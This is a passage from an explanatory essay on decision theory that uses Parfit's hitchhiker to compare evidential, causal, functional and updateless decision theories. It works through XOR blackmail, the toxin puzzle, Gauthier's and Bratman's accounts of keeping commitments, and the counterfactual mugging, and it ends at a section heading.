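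Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticise EDT themselves, think the smoking lesion problem is unfair to it. If everyone facing this choice followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the agent's probabilities to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, and be unaware of both this and her own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

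They also describe a case in which the correlation does hold among EDT agents, because they act on it. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her and that she will lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, which maintains the correlation.

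### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to test EDT with XOR blackmail, a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who is always honest and can predict her perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter in just two cases: either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two", here termites or payment.) The letter explains all this, and she knows it is true.

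| | She would pay on receiving the letter | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter has arrived, which leaves only the top left and bottom right cells. Given that she pays, the probability of termites is 0 and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, the probability is 1 and she loses $1,000,000, so under EDT she pays.

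Paying the blackmailer does not affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of an infestation is 1%, a homeowner who would refuse to pay has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. One who would pay has an expected loss of 10,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990, because her willingness to pay gives the blackmailer a reason to write to her whenever her house has no termites.

The tickle defence doesn't help because the correlation doesn't come from her desires. Her willingness to pay was not evidence about termites before the letter arrived, and only the blackmailer's rule for sending letters linked the two. However well she knows her own mind, the letter and a refusal together still imply that she has termites. Requiring that an act still look best on the assumption that she has decided on it doesn't help either, because a homeowner who is nearly certain she will pay still thinks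 that refusing would mean termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT can keep her from paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, in which case she can't evaluate it at all.

An evidentialist might reply that, among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have ruined ones. That is true, but the letter reaches the two groups in different circumstances. The hitchhiker case has a similar structure, since refusing looks better only among travellers who reach town. In both cases an EDT agent compares only people who share her latest observation, even though her own disposition helped determine whether she would make it. (An updateless version of EDT, which judges policies from before the observation, refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver.)

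Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove this, because FDT also recommends taking one box, without treating the choice as good news. They report Ahmed's reply that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since taking it is not evidence that things are fine.

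They think their own case is harder for EDT to explain away. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red after tails and 10% likely after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red, and his captors then erase his memory. He is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

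He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may see red in both rounds, with the second light rigged, which leaves the probability at 90%. Or he may have seen green in the first round, in which case the two lights cancel out and the probability is 50%. He doesn't know which, so his confidence falls between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he should pay, although the coin has already landed and he has no later decision to protect. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason after memory loss. On one rival view, paying doesn't lower the probability of torture.

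### Can deliberation reconcile EDT with CDT?

Eells applied the same defence to Newcomb's problem, where it leads an EDT agent who knows her own beliefs and desires to take both boxes. The defence assumes that she can gain this self-knowledge by thinking about what to do, but Skyrms argued that she might not.

In Skyrms's model, the agent starts unsure what she will choose and gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. Let *g* be the probability that box B is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing looks better as long as 1,000,000 × *g* is more than 1,000, or *g* is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that *g* shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of either act. An agent who starts undecided therefore leans more and more towards one box until *g* has fallen to 0.001. The two acts then look equally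 good, so she stops there, nearly but not fully certain that she will take one box.

Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, since her act is still evidence about the box and she might gain that evidence by reflecting further. In his model, *g* keeps shrinking as she deliberates, whichever act she favours. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once *g* falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes, so EDT then agrees with CDT.

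Huttegger limits this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. If an agent believes that the predictor knows things about her decision-making that she can't discover, she may never get *g* low enough, and may still take one box.

Khan objects that the method fails for a different problem, Death in Damascus. A woman learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. A simple EDT agent stays, because she expects to meet Death in either city and can at least save the fare. A simple CDT agent can't settle, since each plan makes the other city look safer. In a more sophisticated version of CDT, due to James Joyce, deliberation ends with a probability of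 fleeing a little below one half. (Khan gives 0.474, though these payoffs and a 99% accurate Death imply about 0.449.)

Let *s* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *f* the probability that he is there given that she flees. EDT values staying at 10*s* and fleeing at 9 − 10*f*, so the two are equal when *s* + *f* = 0.9. Khan supposes that deliberation moves *s* and *f* equal distances towards their average, so their sum never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, both end at 0.5, and she stays because staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. If their sum starts below 0.9, she flees. Her choice therefore depends on the starting probabilities, and she reaches Joyce's answer only under very particular assumptions about how deliberation proceeds. This difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the choice there depends on the difference between two probabilities,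 which deliberation always reduces.

Khan's objection shows that Huttegger has not reconciled the two theories in general, but it does not undermine his result for Newcomb's problem. That result is relevant to the blindfolded traveller, because declining to pay is never worse for her if the driver's decision is independent of her choice. If she knows her own mind as well as he does, her reasoning will lead her to decline, and he will probably have left her behind. If she thinks her face shows him something she can't find by reflection, authorising the payment is still evidence that he took her with him, so EDT recommends it.

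## Keeping a plan that was rational to adopt

A traveller who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay because, once she is in town, she judges the payment on its own. Some philosophers, of whom David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the best known, think she should judge it as the last step of a plan. They argue that if it was rational in the desert to plan to get a lift and pay for it, it is rational in town to carry out the plan. On their account, the traveller can rely on her ability to make a decision and keep to it, so she doesn't need a contract with her bank.

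### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that people who care only about satisfying their own preferences still have reason to keep mutually beneficial agreements. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who share that disposition, because having it brings the most utility one can get in practice from dealing with them. Once someone has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. Gauthier calls such a person a constrained maximiser, as opposed to a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever is best for her at each moment.

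In the Prisoner's Dilemma, constrained maximisers can serve less time on average than straightforward ones. The sentences are the same as before: one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and, if only one confesses, none for the confessor and eight for the other. Suppose half of all prisoners are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, there is an 80% chance that they recognise each other and both stay silent; otherwise both confess. A straightforward maximiser always confesses, and has a 10% chance of fooling a constrained partner into staying silent. Constrained maximisers then serve 3.55 years on average and straightforward ones 4.75. If straightforward maximisers could fool their constrained partners 80% of the time, constrained maximisers would do worse, averaging 4.6 years against 3.

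Gauthier therefore has to assume that we are "translucent", meaning that others can judge whether we are trustworthy better than by guessing, though not with certainty. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) recalls objecting that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier first replied that translucent people could not keep up the pretence. He later dropped that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits are for someone who could get away with insincerity, and concludes that Gauthier needs his original assumption.

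The hitchhiker case has this assumption built in. The traveller also doesn't have to worry about being exploited, because the driver does his part before she has to do hers.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute travellers

In the decision tree for this case, the traveller settles on a plan in the desert, the driver takes her or leaves her, and, if she reaches town, she pays or refuses. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three kinds of chooser by how they connect their earlier and later choices.

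A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. In the desert she plans to pay, but in town she reconsiders and refuses.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the decision tree. She foresees that she would refuse to pay once in town, so she rules out the plan to take the lift and pay, and looks for the best plan she would carry out. The CDT agent who sends her bank an irrevocable instruction is a sophisticated chooser.

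A resolute chooser adopts the plan of paying and then keeps to it, although refusing would be better for her when the time comes.

Suppose the driver predicts what each of them will do with 99% accuracy, and the bank charges 5,000 for its instruction.

| Chooser | Expected utility with no way to bind herself | Expected utility if the bank offers its instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 10,000 | 10,000 (she sees no need for it) |
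| Sophisticated | 10,000 | 984,010 |
| Resolute | 989,010 | 989,010 (she doesn't need it) |

The resolute traveller does best because the driver foresees that she will pay. If he could read only a traveller's present intention, the myopic traveller would do better than anyone, because she would sincerely plan to pay, get the ride, and then keep her money.

Sophisticated choice assumes what McClennen calls separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point in a decision tree depends only on what lies ahead. On this principle, a traveller who has reached town should choose as if she had just woken up there with no past. McClennen rejects separability because people who follow it do worse by their own standards. They either lose the lift or spend resources guarding against their own later choices. His critics can accept that resolute people do better and still ask why the last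 act, paying the driver, is rational. Holton (2009), in his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, raises the related worry that if an agent's ranking of her options is settled when she forms a resolution, she resembles a machine locked into its plan and has too little control over what she does when the time comes.

### Gauthier's revised test

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) replaces dispositions with ways of deliberating, which gives the traveller's own reasoning a larger role. Gauthier adapts David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain if they harvested both farms together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. He is a poor liar, and he can't sincerely promise to do what he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. His neighbour therefore doesn't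 help him.

Gauthier thinks it would confuse rationality with a limit on one's powers to reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational farmer can do. The reply resembles Lewis's claim that two-boxers never had a chance of the million. A rational agent chooses among the acts that are possible for her, and her being rational doesn't make the acts she rejects impossible. If choosing well regularly leaves her worse off by her own standards, he suspects that she has the wrong account of her reasons.

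On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the benefits of the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads her to choose. For example, she can give a sincere assurance only if she will later see sufficient reason to honour it. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, even when another act would be better for her at the time.

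Gauthier still has to say which commitments to keep. Keeping all of them can't be right, because someone may have sincerely but foolishly promised to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a vital interview. People also shouldn't keep only the commitments that were the best they could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If buyers went back on every offer they later thought too generous, sellers would have no reason to trust them.

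His solution is for the agent to compare, at the time of action, how well she expects her life to go if she keeps her commitment with how well she expects it would have gone if she had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, she should choose the best act compatible with it. If it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

Once in town, the traveller ends up with 999,000 if she honours her assurance. If she had given none, she could have expected at most 10,000, from the 1% chance that the driver would misread her, so she should pay. The 1,000,000 she could get by refusing is irrelevant unless the assurance proves foolish.

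This test also applies to harder bargains. If she had promised the driver 500,000 when he would have accepted 1,000, she should still pay, because she would be left with 500,000, far more than the 10,000 she would have had without the rescue. Only a price above 990,000 would make the promise foolish. But if she discovers on the way that the driver rescues everyone he finds, she would have had 1,000,000 without promising anything, so by Gauthier's test she may keep her money. Many people would think she still owes it to him, but Gauthier says his essay is about rationality, not morality.

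### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which a plan is worth adopting but carrying it out benefits nobody. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day without lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She does not have to drink it to get the money. She may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

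If a day's illness lowers her utility by 1,000, the utilities match the hitchhiker's: 999,000 for forming the intention and drinking, 1,000,000 for forming it and not drinking, and 0 for never forming it. Mele observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that she seems to have a reason to intend to drink the toxin but none to drink it. Kavka thinks she will struggle to form the intention because she knows that tomorrow afternoon she will have every reason to pour the toxin away.

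Gauthier says she should drink the toxin. Drinking leaves her far better off than if she had formed no intention, so it is rational by his test. Because she knows this, she can form the intention tonight. He asks us to suppose that she could convince the billionaire only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that would release the toxin into her mouth at the appointed time. Most people would agree that a million dollars makes this worthwhile. Deciding to drink would bring her the same money without the night on the couch.

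A critic can accept all of this except that drinking is rational. The straps are useful because they remove her choice about drinking, but the puzzle is about what to do when she has a choice. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking is rational whenever intending to drink is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports no widespread agreement that it is rational to drink, and notes that some philosophers count this verdict against Gauthier and McClennen.

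### Bratman on when to stop

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that rational agents should take their plans seriously, but he doesn't think they should drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he explains that people plan ahead because they have limited time to think and need to be able to predict what they will do. Someone who reconsidered everything from scratch would lose the benefits of planning, so people have some reason to stick to a plan if nothing is wrong with it.

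Bratman judges whether it is rational to keep a plan by asking how the agent will see the matter when the plan ends. Holton divides this "no-regret condition" into two requirements, that she would be glad to have stuck to the plan and that she would regret having abandoned it. Someone saving for retirement may be tempted to spend this month's contribution, but she meets both requirements because in old age she will be glad if she saved it and sorry if she spent it.

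The woman with the toxin meets neither. By the afternoon she either has the million or doesn't. Drinking the toxin would only make her ill, and she wouldn't regret refusing it. Her earlier reason for forming the intention to drink therefore gives her no reason to carry it out. Bratman also holds that nobody can rationally form an intention she believes she should abandon when the time comes, so on his view a rational agent doesn't get the money.

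The same reasoning applies to the traveller. Her lift is what Bratman calls an autonomous benefit, which *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* defines as one that comes from forming an intention and not from carrying it out. Once in town, she will not regret keeping her money unless she feels guilty, and the standard utilities already include any guilt. So Bratman's condition leads her to refuse to pay, and a driver who predicts accurately leaves her behind.

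Holton doubts that Bratman's condition works in general. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. He should clearly settle on one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he will have no regrets whatever he does, and if he is discontented, he will have regrets either way. So it can be rational to keep to a plan that fails the condition. This doesn't help the traveller much, though, because Yuri can still gain from constancy, while the traveller has already received everything the driver can give her.

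A traveller who never asks herself whether to pay might do better. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people often stick to their intentions out of habit, without deliberating, and that such habits can be justified by their general usefulness. She might pay out of habit, as people do when they settle a restaurant bill. But Bratman limits this justification to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. Once she asks herself at the cash machine whether to pay, she can no longer rely on habit to settle the question.

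### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit challenges Gauthier more directly with his view that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. He returns to the islander who became disposed to ignore threats, then refused to give a bomber a coconut and died as a result. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that refusing was rational because the disposition had been a good bet. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition improved her life. Someone about to be killed for ignoring a threat would normally no longer have that reason.

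Parfit therefore changes the story so that the disposition once saved the islander's life and a rescue party has just landed. If the islander hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Acquiring the disposition has still done him more good than harm, because without it he would already have died. So even on Gauthier's amended view, he should refuse and be blown up. Parfit asks why anyone should die to remain faithful to a disposition merely because it once saved him.

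Gauthier could say instead that an act is rational only if having the disposition benefits the agent at the time she acts. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut, but the traveller could rationally keep her money, because the trustworthiness that helped her in the desert only costs her money once she reaches the cash machine.

Parfit finished his paper in 1994 without considering *Assure and Threaten*, but his story of the islander also causes trouble for the test Gauthier sets out there. By that test the islander should let the bomb go off, because keeping to his policy means dying now, whereas he would have died earlier if he had never adopted it. Gauthier might answer that a sensible policy would have made an exception for disasters. Parfit replies first that an exception might have made the policy less effective, and second that anyone who allows exceptions to ignoring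 threats must also allow them to keeping promises. The second reply has little force against the traveller, who could make an exception for ruinous promises and still pay 1,000, so the driver would still take her. The first is more serious, because it describes a case in which the test has a fatal result and no better policy was available.

Another of Parfit's objections applies only to Gauthier's earlier view. Suppose the robber in Parfit's other story can see that the house owner has taken the drug and knows what it does. The owner still burns his manuscripts and beats his children, though these crazy acts now serve no purpose. They come from an advantageous disposition, so they are rational on the earlier view. The revised test avoids this conclusion because taking the drug did not commit him to a plan that required beating his children.

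### Assurances and failed threats

If it is rational to keep commitments that were worth making, the same might seem to apply to threats. Gauthier accepted this even for nuclear retaliation, arguing in 1984 that if it was rational to deter an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, it would be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) similarly held that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Kavka and Lewis treated whether to threaten and whether to retaliate as separate questions.

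By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind, and explained why with another farming story. Two neighbours have always shared the upkeep of a lane. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop contributing, knowing that the nearer one would rather maintain the lane alone than lose it. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. The other stops contributing anyway, and she has to decide whether to carry out her threat. Suppose maintaining the lane alone is worth 6 to her and a ruined lane is worth 0.

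| Commitment | Keep it | Never have made it | Break it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's assurance | 999,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The intention to drink the toxin | 999,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The threat about the lane | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Keeping either of the first two commitments is worse than breaking it but far better than never having made it. Carrying out the threat is worse than either backing down or never having made it, so by Gauthier's test the farmer should back down. Because she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier traces the difference to when the agent has to act. She has to honour an assurance after it has worked, as the traveller does after getting her lift, but she has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, when she has learned that making it did her no good.

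The separation is less clean than this suggests, because assurances can also turn out badly. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and he won't know which until after the neighbour has helped. An unconditional promise to return the help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, more than the 5 he gets by working alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so by the test he should break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, less than the 9 she gets by working alone, so she declines. Both would have had a higher expected payoff if he had been able to bind himself to help whatever happened.

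Gauthier tries to recover such commitments by placing them within policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. The policy has deterred nine competitors, gaining the firm 3 each time, but a tenth cuts its prices anyway, and retaliating would cost 10. Judged alone, that threat has failed and the firm should not carry it out. Judged as part of the policy, retaliating still leaves the firm 27 − 10 = 17 better off than if it had never had the policy, so it should retaliate. Gauthier acknowledges that, once policies are included, his account no longer sharply separates assurances from threats. It rules out only threats that would lose the agent more, if carried out, than the whole policy gains, including those he calls "apocalyptic".

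So whether it is rational to carry out a failed threat depends on whether the agent made it as part of a policy. If two firms made the same ten threats with the same results, only the one that made them as a policy should retaliate. Gauthier can accept this, since he thinks intentions give people reasons, but it means his test separates commitments by their overall results and not by whether they are assurances or threats. The traveller's promise passes either way, because she has to pay only if it has already saved her.

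An agent who follows the test will sometimes be worse off for it. She can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, even if doing so would very probably save her, because she knows she would not carry it out. Under Gauthier's 1984 view she could make the threat, but if it failed she would carry it out knowing that doing so would ruin her. Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in an agent's life.

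## Functional and updateless decision theory: choose the rule, not the act

A traveller who follows functional decision theory (FDT) pays the driver once she is in town, even if she had promised him nothing. Gauthier's test, by contrast, applies only to commitments an agent has actually made. Under FDT and its close relatives, she chooses the rule with the best expected results, taking into account how the rule affects whether she reaches town, and follows it.

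### From transparent boxes to FDT

Several writers reached this idea within a few years. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher used transparent boxes to argue that an agent can have good reason to leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong in 2009, and his approach became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's agent works out which response to an observation would be best according to the beliefs she started with, without revising her probabilities after observing it.

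In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent chooses as though she were determining the result of an abstract computation, which may run both in her brain and in a predictor's model of her. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, published the same year, the philosopher Christopher Meacham set out cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, given her initial beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares count all four writers among the forerunners of FDT, along with Gauthier and Spohn.

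### What FDT changes in the formula

CDT ranks an act *a* by Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) × U(*o*). The corresponding formula for FDT is

Σ P(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

Here *F* is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function, and *F*(*x*) is the act it gives when her observations are *x*. (In the full version, her probabilities and a graph of what depends on what are also inputs to *F*.)

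A CDT agent supposes that her body does something else and works out the effects. An FDT agent instead supposes that her decision function has a different output, and changes everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on the same sum, so it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still showed 7336. If both calculators happened to be pink, though, imagining one in a different colour would be no reason to imagine the other changing colour too.

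The other difference is how she uses her observations. She takes *x* as given in CDT, while in FDT it only tells her which output she is choosing. The traveller at the cash machine chooses *F*(town), her response to finding herself in town, but she doesn't assume she is in town when she works out what each response would lead to. Paying is therefore worth 989,010 and refusing 10,000, the same as the matching policies were in the desert, so she pays.

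She knows she is in town, and she doesn't think that paying sends a signal back to the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the imagined situations as tools for comparing outputs, not as things the agent believes. So she can be certain that the driver rescued her and still reason that, if her procedure's response to reaching town were to refuse to pay, the driver would probably have left her behind.

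This formula selects a response to one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy at once, though they say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one seeing the number 1 and the other the number 2, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own number must guess what the other will do before it can choose a button, while one that chooses a whole policy can pick "left for 1, right for 2". The hitchhiker has only one decision to make, so she would act the same way under both versions.

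### The transparent boxes at 99% accuracy

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind after seeing that both boxes are full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, and let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes if box B is empty.

| Response to a full box B | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
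|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 1,000,000 | 1,000 × *q* | 990,000 + 10*q* |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 × *q* | 1,001,000 | 10,010 + 990*q* |

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the last figure as "$110,00 + *q* · $990".) Taking one box is far better whatever *q* is. An agent who finds box B empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so *q* should be 1, which makes taking one box worth $990,010 and taking both worth $11,000.

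When *q* is 1, every outcome in this table is 1,000 higher than the matching outcome for the hitchhiker. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the gap between the options, so it is 979,010 in both problems. The consolation prize in box A is therefore no reason to treat the cases differently, and an FDT agent takes one box for the same reason she pays the driver.

Critics sometimes object that such problems are incoherent, because an agent who has seen a prediction could set out to falsify it. Suppose the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take one box, without specifying under what conditions. An agent who takes one box only when box B is empty will prove her wrong every time. Meacham ruled out such policies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, prefer to make the prediction depend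 on the agent's decision rule rather than her eventual decision. The predictor in the table does this by predicting only the agent's response to a full box. Similarly, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker predicts what the traveller would do in town, so if he leaves her in the desert, nothing she does there can prove him wrong.

### Two changes that are often run together

FDT combines a new view of what an agent's choice can affect with the idea that she should not take her observations as given. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two ideas by drawing each problem as a graph with separate nodes for the agent's decision and her decision rule.

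They classify theories in two ways, which gives six theories in total. First, a theory is updateful if the agent evaluates her decision given what she has observed, and updateless if she evaluates her decision rule without assuming those observations. Second, a theory is evidential, causal or functional. An evidential agent treats her choice as evidence about the world. A causal agent considers its physical effects. A functional agent also considers its logical consequences, since if her program gave a different output, it would do so everywhere it runs.

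| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Confess |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Confess |
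| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Stay silent |

The column for the transparent boxes also shows who pays in town. All three updateless agents pay and all three updateful agents refuse, so FDT's unusual view of logical dependence doesn't explain why the traveller pays. An updateful functional agent accepts that the driver's judgement depends on her procedure, but she takes it as given that he trusted her, so she keeps her money, as updateful CDT and EDT agents do.

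An updateless causal agent needs no special logic, because her decision rule is a physical fact about her and the driver's judgement is one of its effects. She supposes that she had a different rule all along, finds that a rule of refusing would probably have left her in the desert, and pays. She has to change both parts of the CDT calculation to get this result. If she evaluated her rule but assumed that she was in town, she would refuse. If she set aside her being in town but evaluated only her act, she would also refuse, like the blindfolded CDT agent, because the driver has already decided.

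Logical dependence matters when an agent faces a copy of herself. Suppose two prisoners run the same program. A causal agent treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so she confesses. A functional agent reasons that if the program behaved differently, both copies would choose differently, so she stays silent.

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent who follows it pays the driver and cooperates with a copy, as an FDT agent does, and the theory needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. The two theories seem to differ only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers think are poorly defined anyway. Dai intended his own theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues class it as functional because it seems meant to track the same dependencies as FDT.

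The case for paying in town therefore depends mainly on whether an agent should choose updatelessly.

### What updateless choice costs

An updateless agent can still use new information. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He objects that she should still order avocado if her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs.

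Abram Demski, who has worked on updateless theories, replies in the discussion below the essay that she is comparing policies. Suppose she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is the one she prefers and 0 otherwise. By her earlier beliefs, always ordering avocado is worth 0.7, but ordering whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1, so she orders hummus. An updateless agent behaves like one who updates unless her response to one observation affects which observations she makes, or how well she does in situations she isn't in.

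The counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009, isolates the second of these effects. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have given him the $100 on tails. The agent has to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

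A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100, even though she knows that the coin landed tails and that paying brings her no benefit, whereas CDT and EDT agents keep their money. She would pay even if heads had been only 1% likely, since 0.01 × $10,000 is slightly more than 0.99 × $100.

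The traveller also gives up money for nothing in return at the time, but her willingness to pay has already saved her life, whereas the agent facing the mugger has gained nothing from hers and never will. By Gauthier's revised test, the traveller should pay, but an agent who had promised in advance to pay on tails should break her promise, because keeping it would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never made it. MacDermott and colleagues group Gauthier's 1994 proposal with Dai's and Meacham's as almost the same idea, but its recommendation here differs from theirs. Someone can therefore think the traveller should pay without accepting updateless choice in general.

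Updateless theorists regard the loss on tails as the losing outcome of a good bet. Demski makes this argument about MacAskill's case of an agent who can see a bomb in one of her boxes, comparing complaints about the unlucky outcome to a gambler's complaint that a bet with excellent odds has lost. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler stakes her money before the dice fall, while the agent facing the mugger still has the $100 after the coin toss and can keep it. Before the toss, anyone would want to be the kind of person who pays, but the two sides disagree about whether that gives the agent a reason to pay afterwards.

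The loss can be much larger in cases of blackmail. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has a secret whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer can start a program that will publish the secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day, and once it is running, only payment can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once they receive the demand, which makes them good targets. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts this accurately does not start the program.

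But suppose the blackmailer mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), less than the $1,000 cost of paying. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after she receives the demand and can tell that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and she loses the full $1,000,000. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%.

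Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a version of the blackmail problem in which paying $1 would save the victim from ruin, and calls the advice to refuse insane. He says she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, so it is irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. A 2026 essay, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, suggests that the dispute feels familiar because it restates the old question of whether to give in to a blackmailer. Once a predictor acts on what someone would do in a situation that may never arise, the problem becomes one of game theory.

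Updateless choice also restricts what an agent can value. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, one contributor points out that Dai's theory ranks whole world histories without marking any person in them as "me". Suppose the driver makes his prediction by running a conscious simulation of the traveller at the cash machine. A traveller who cares only about herself might refuse to pay, because if she is the simulation, she will soon cease to exist whatever she does, and if she is the real traveller, paying will cost her 1,000. Dai's theory can't represent this concern, because it makes her care about what happens to the real traveller whichever of the two she is.

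Another contributor replies that even a person with such values would want to bind herself to an updateless policy before finding out where she was. That may be true, but she may not have done so in time, and adopting the policy now would mean changing what she cares about. This limits the claim that updateless theories serve agents well whatever they value.

### What would follow from an impossible output?

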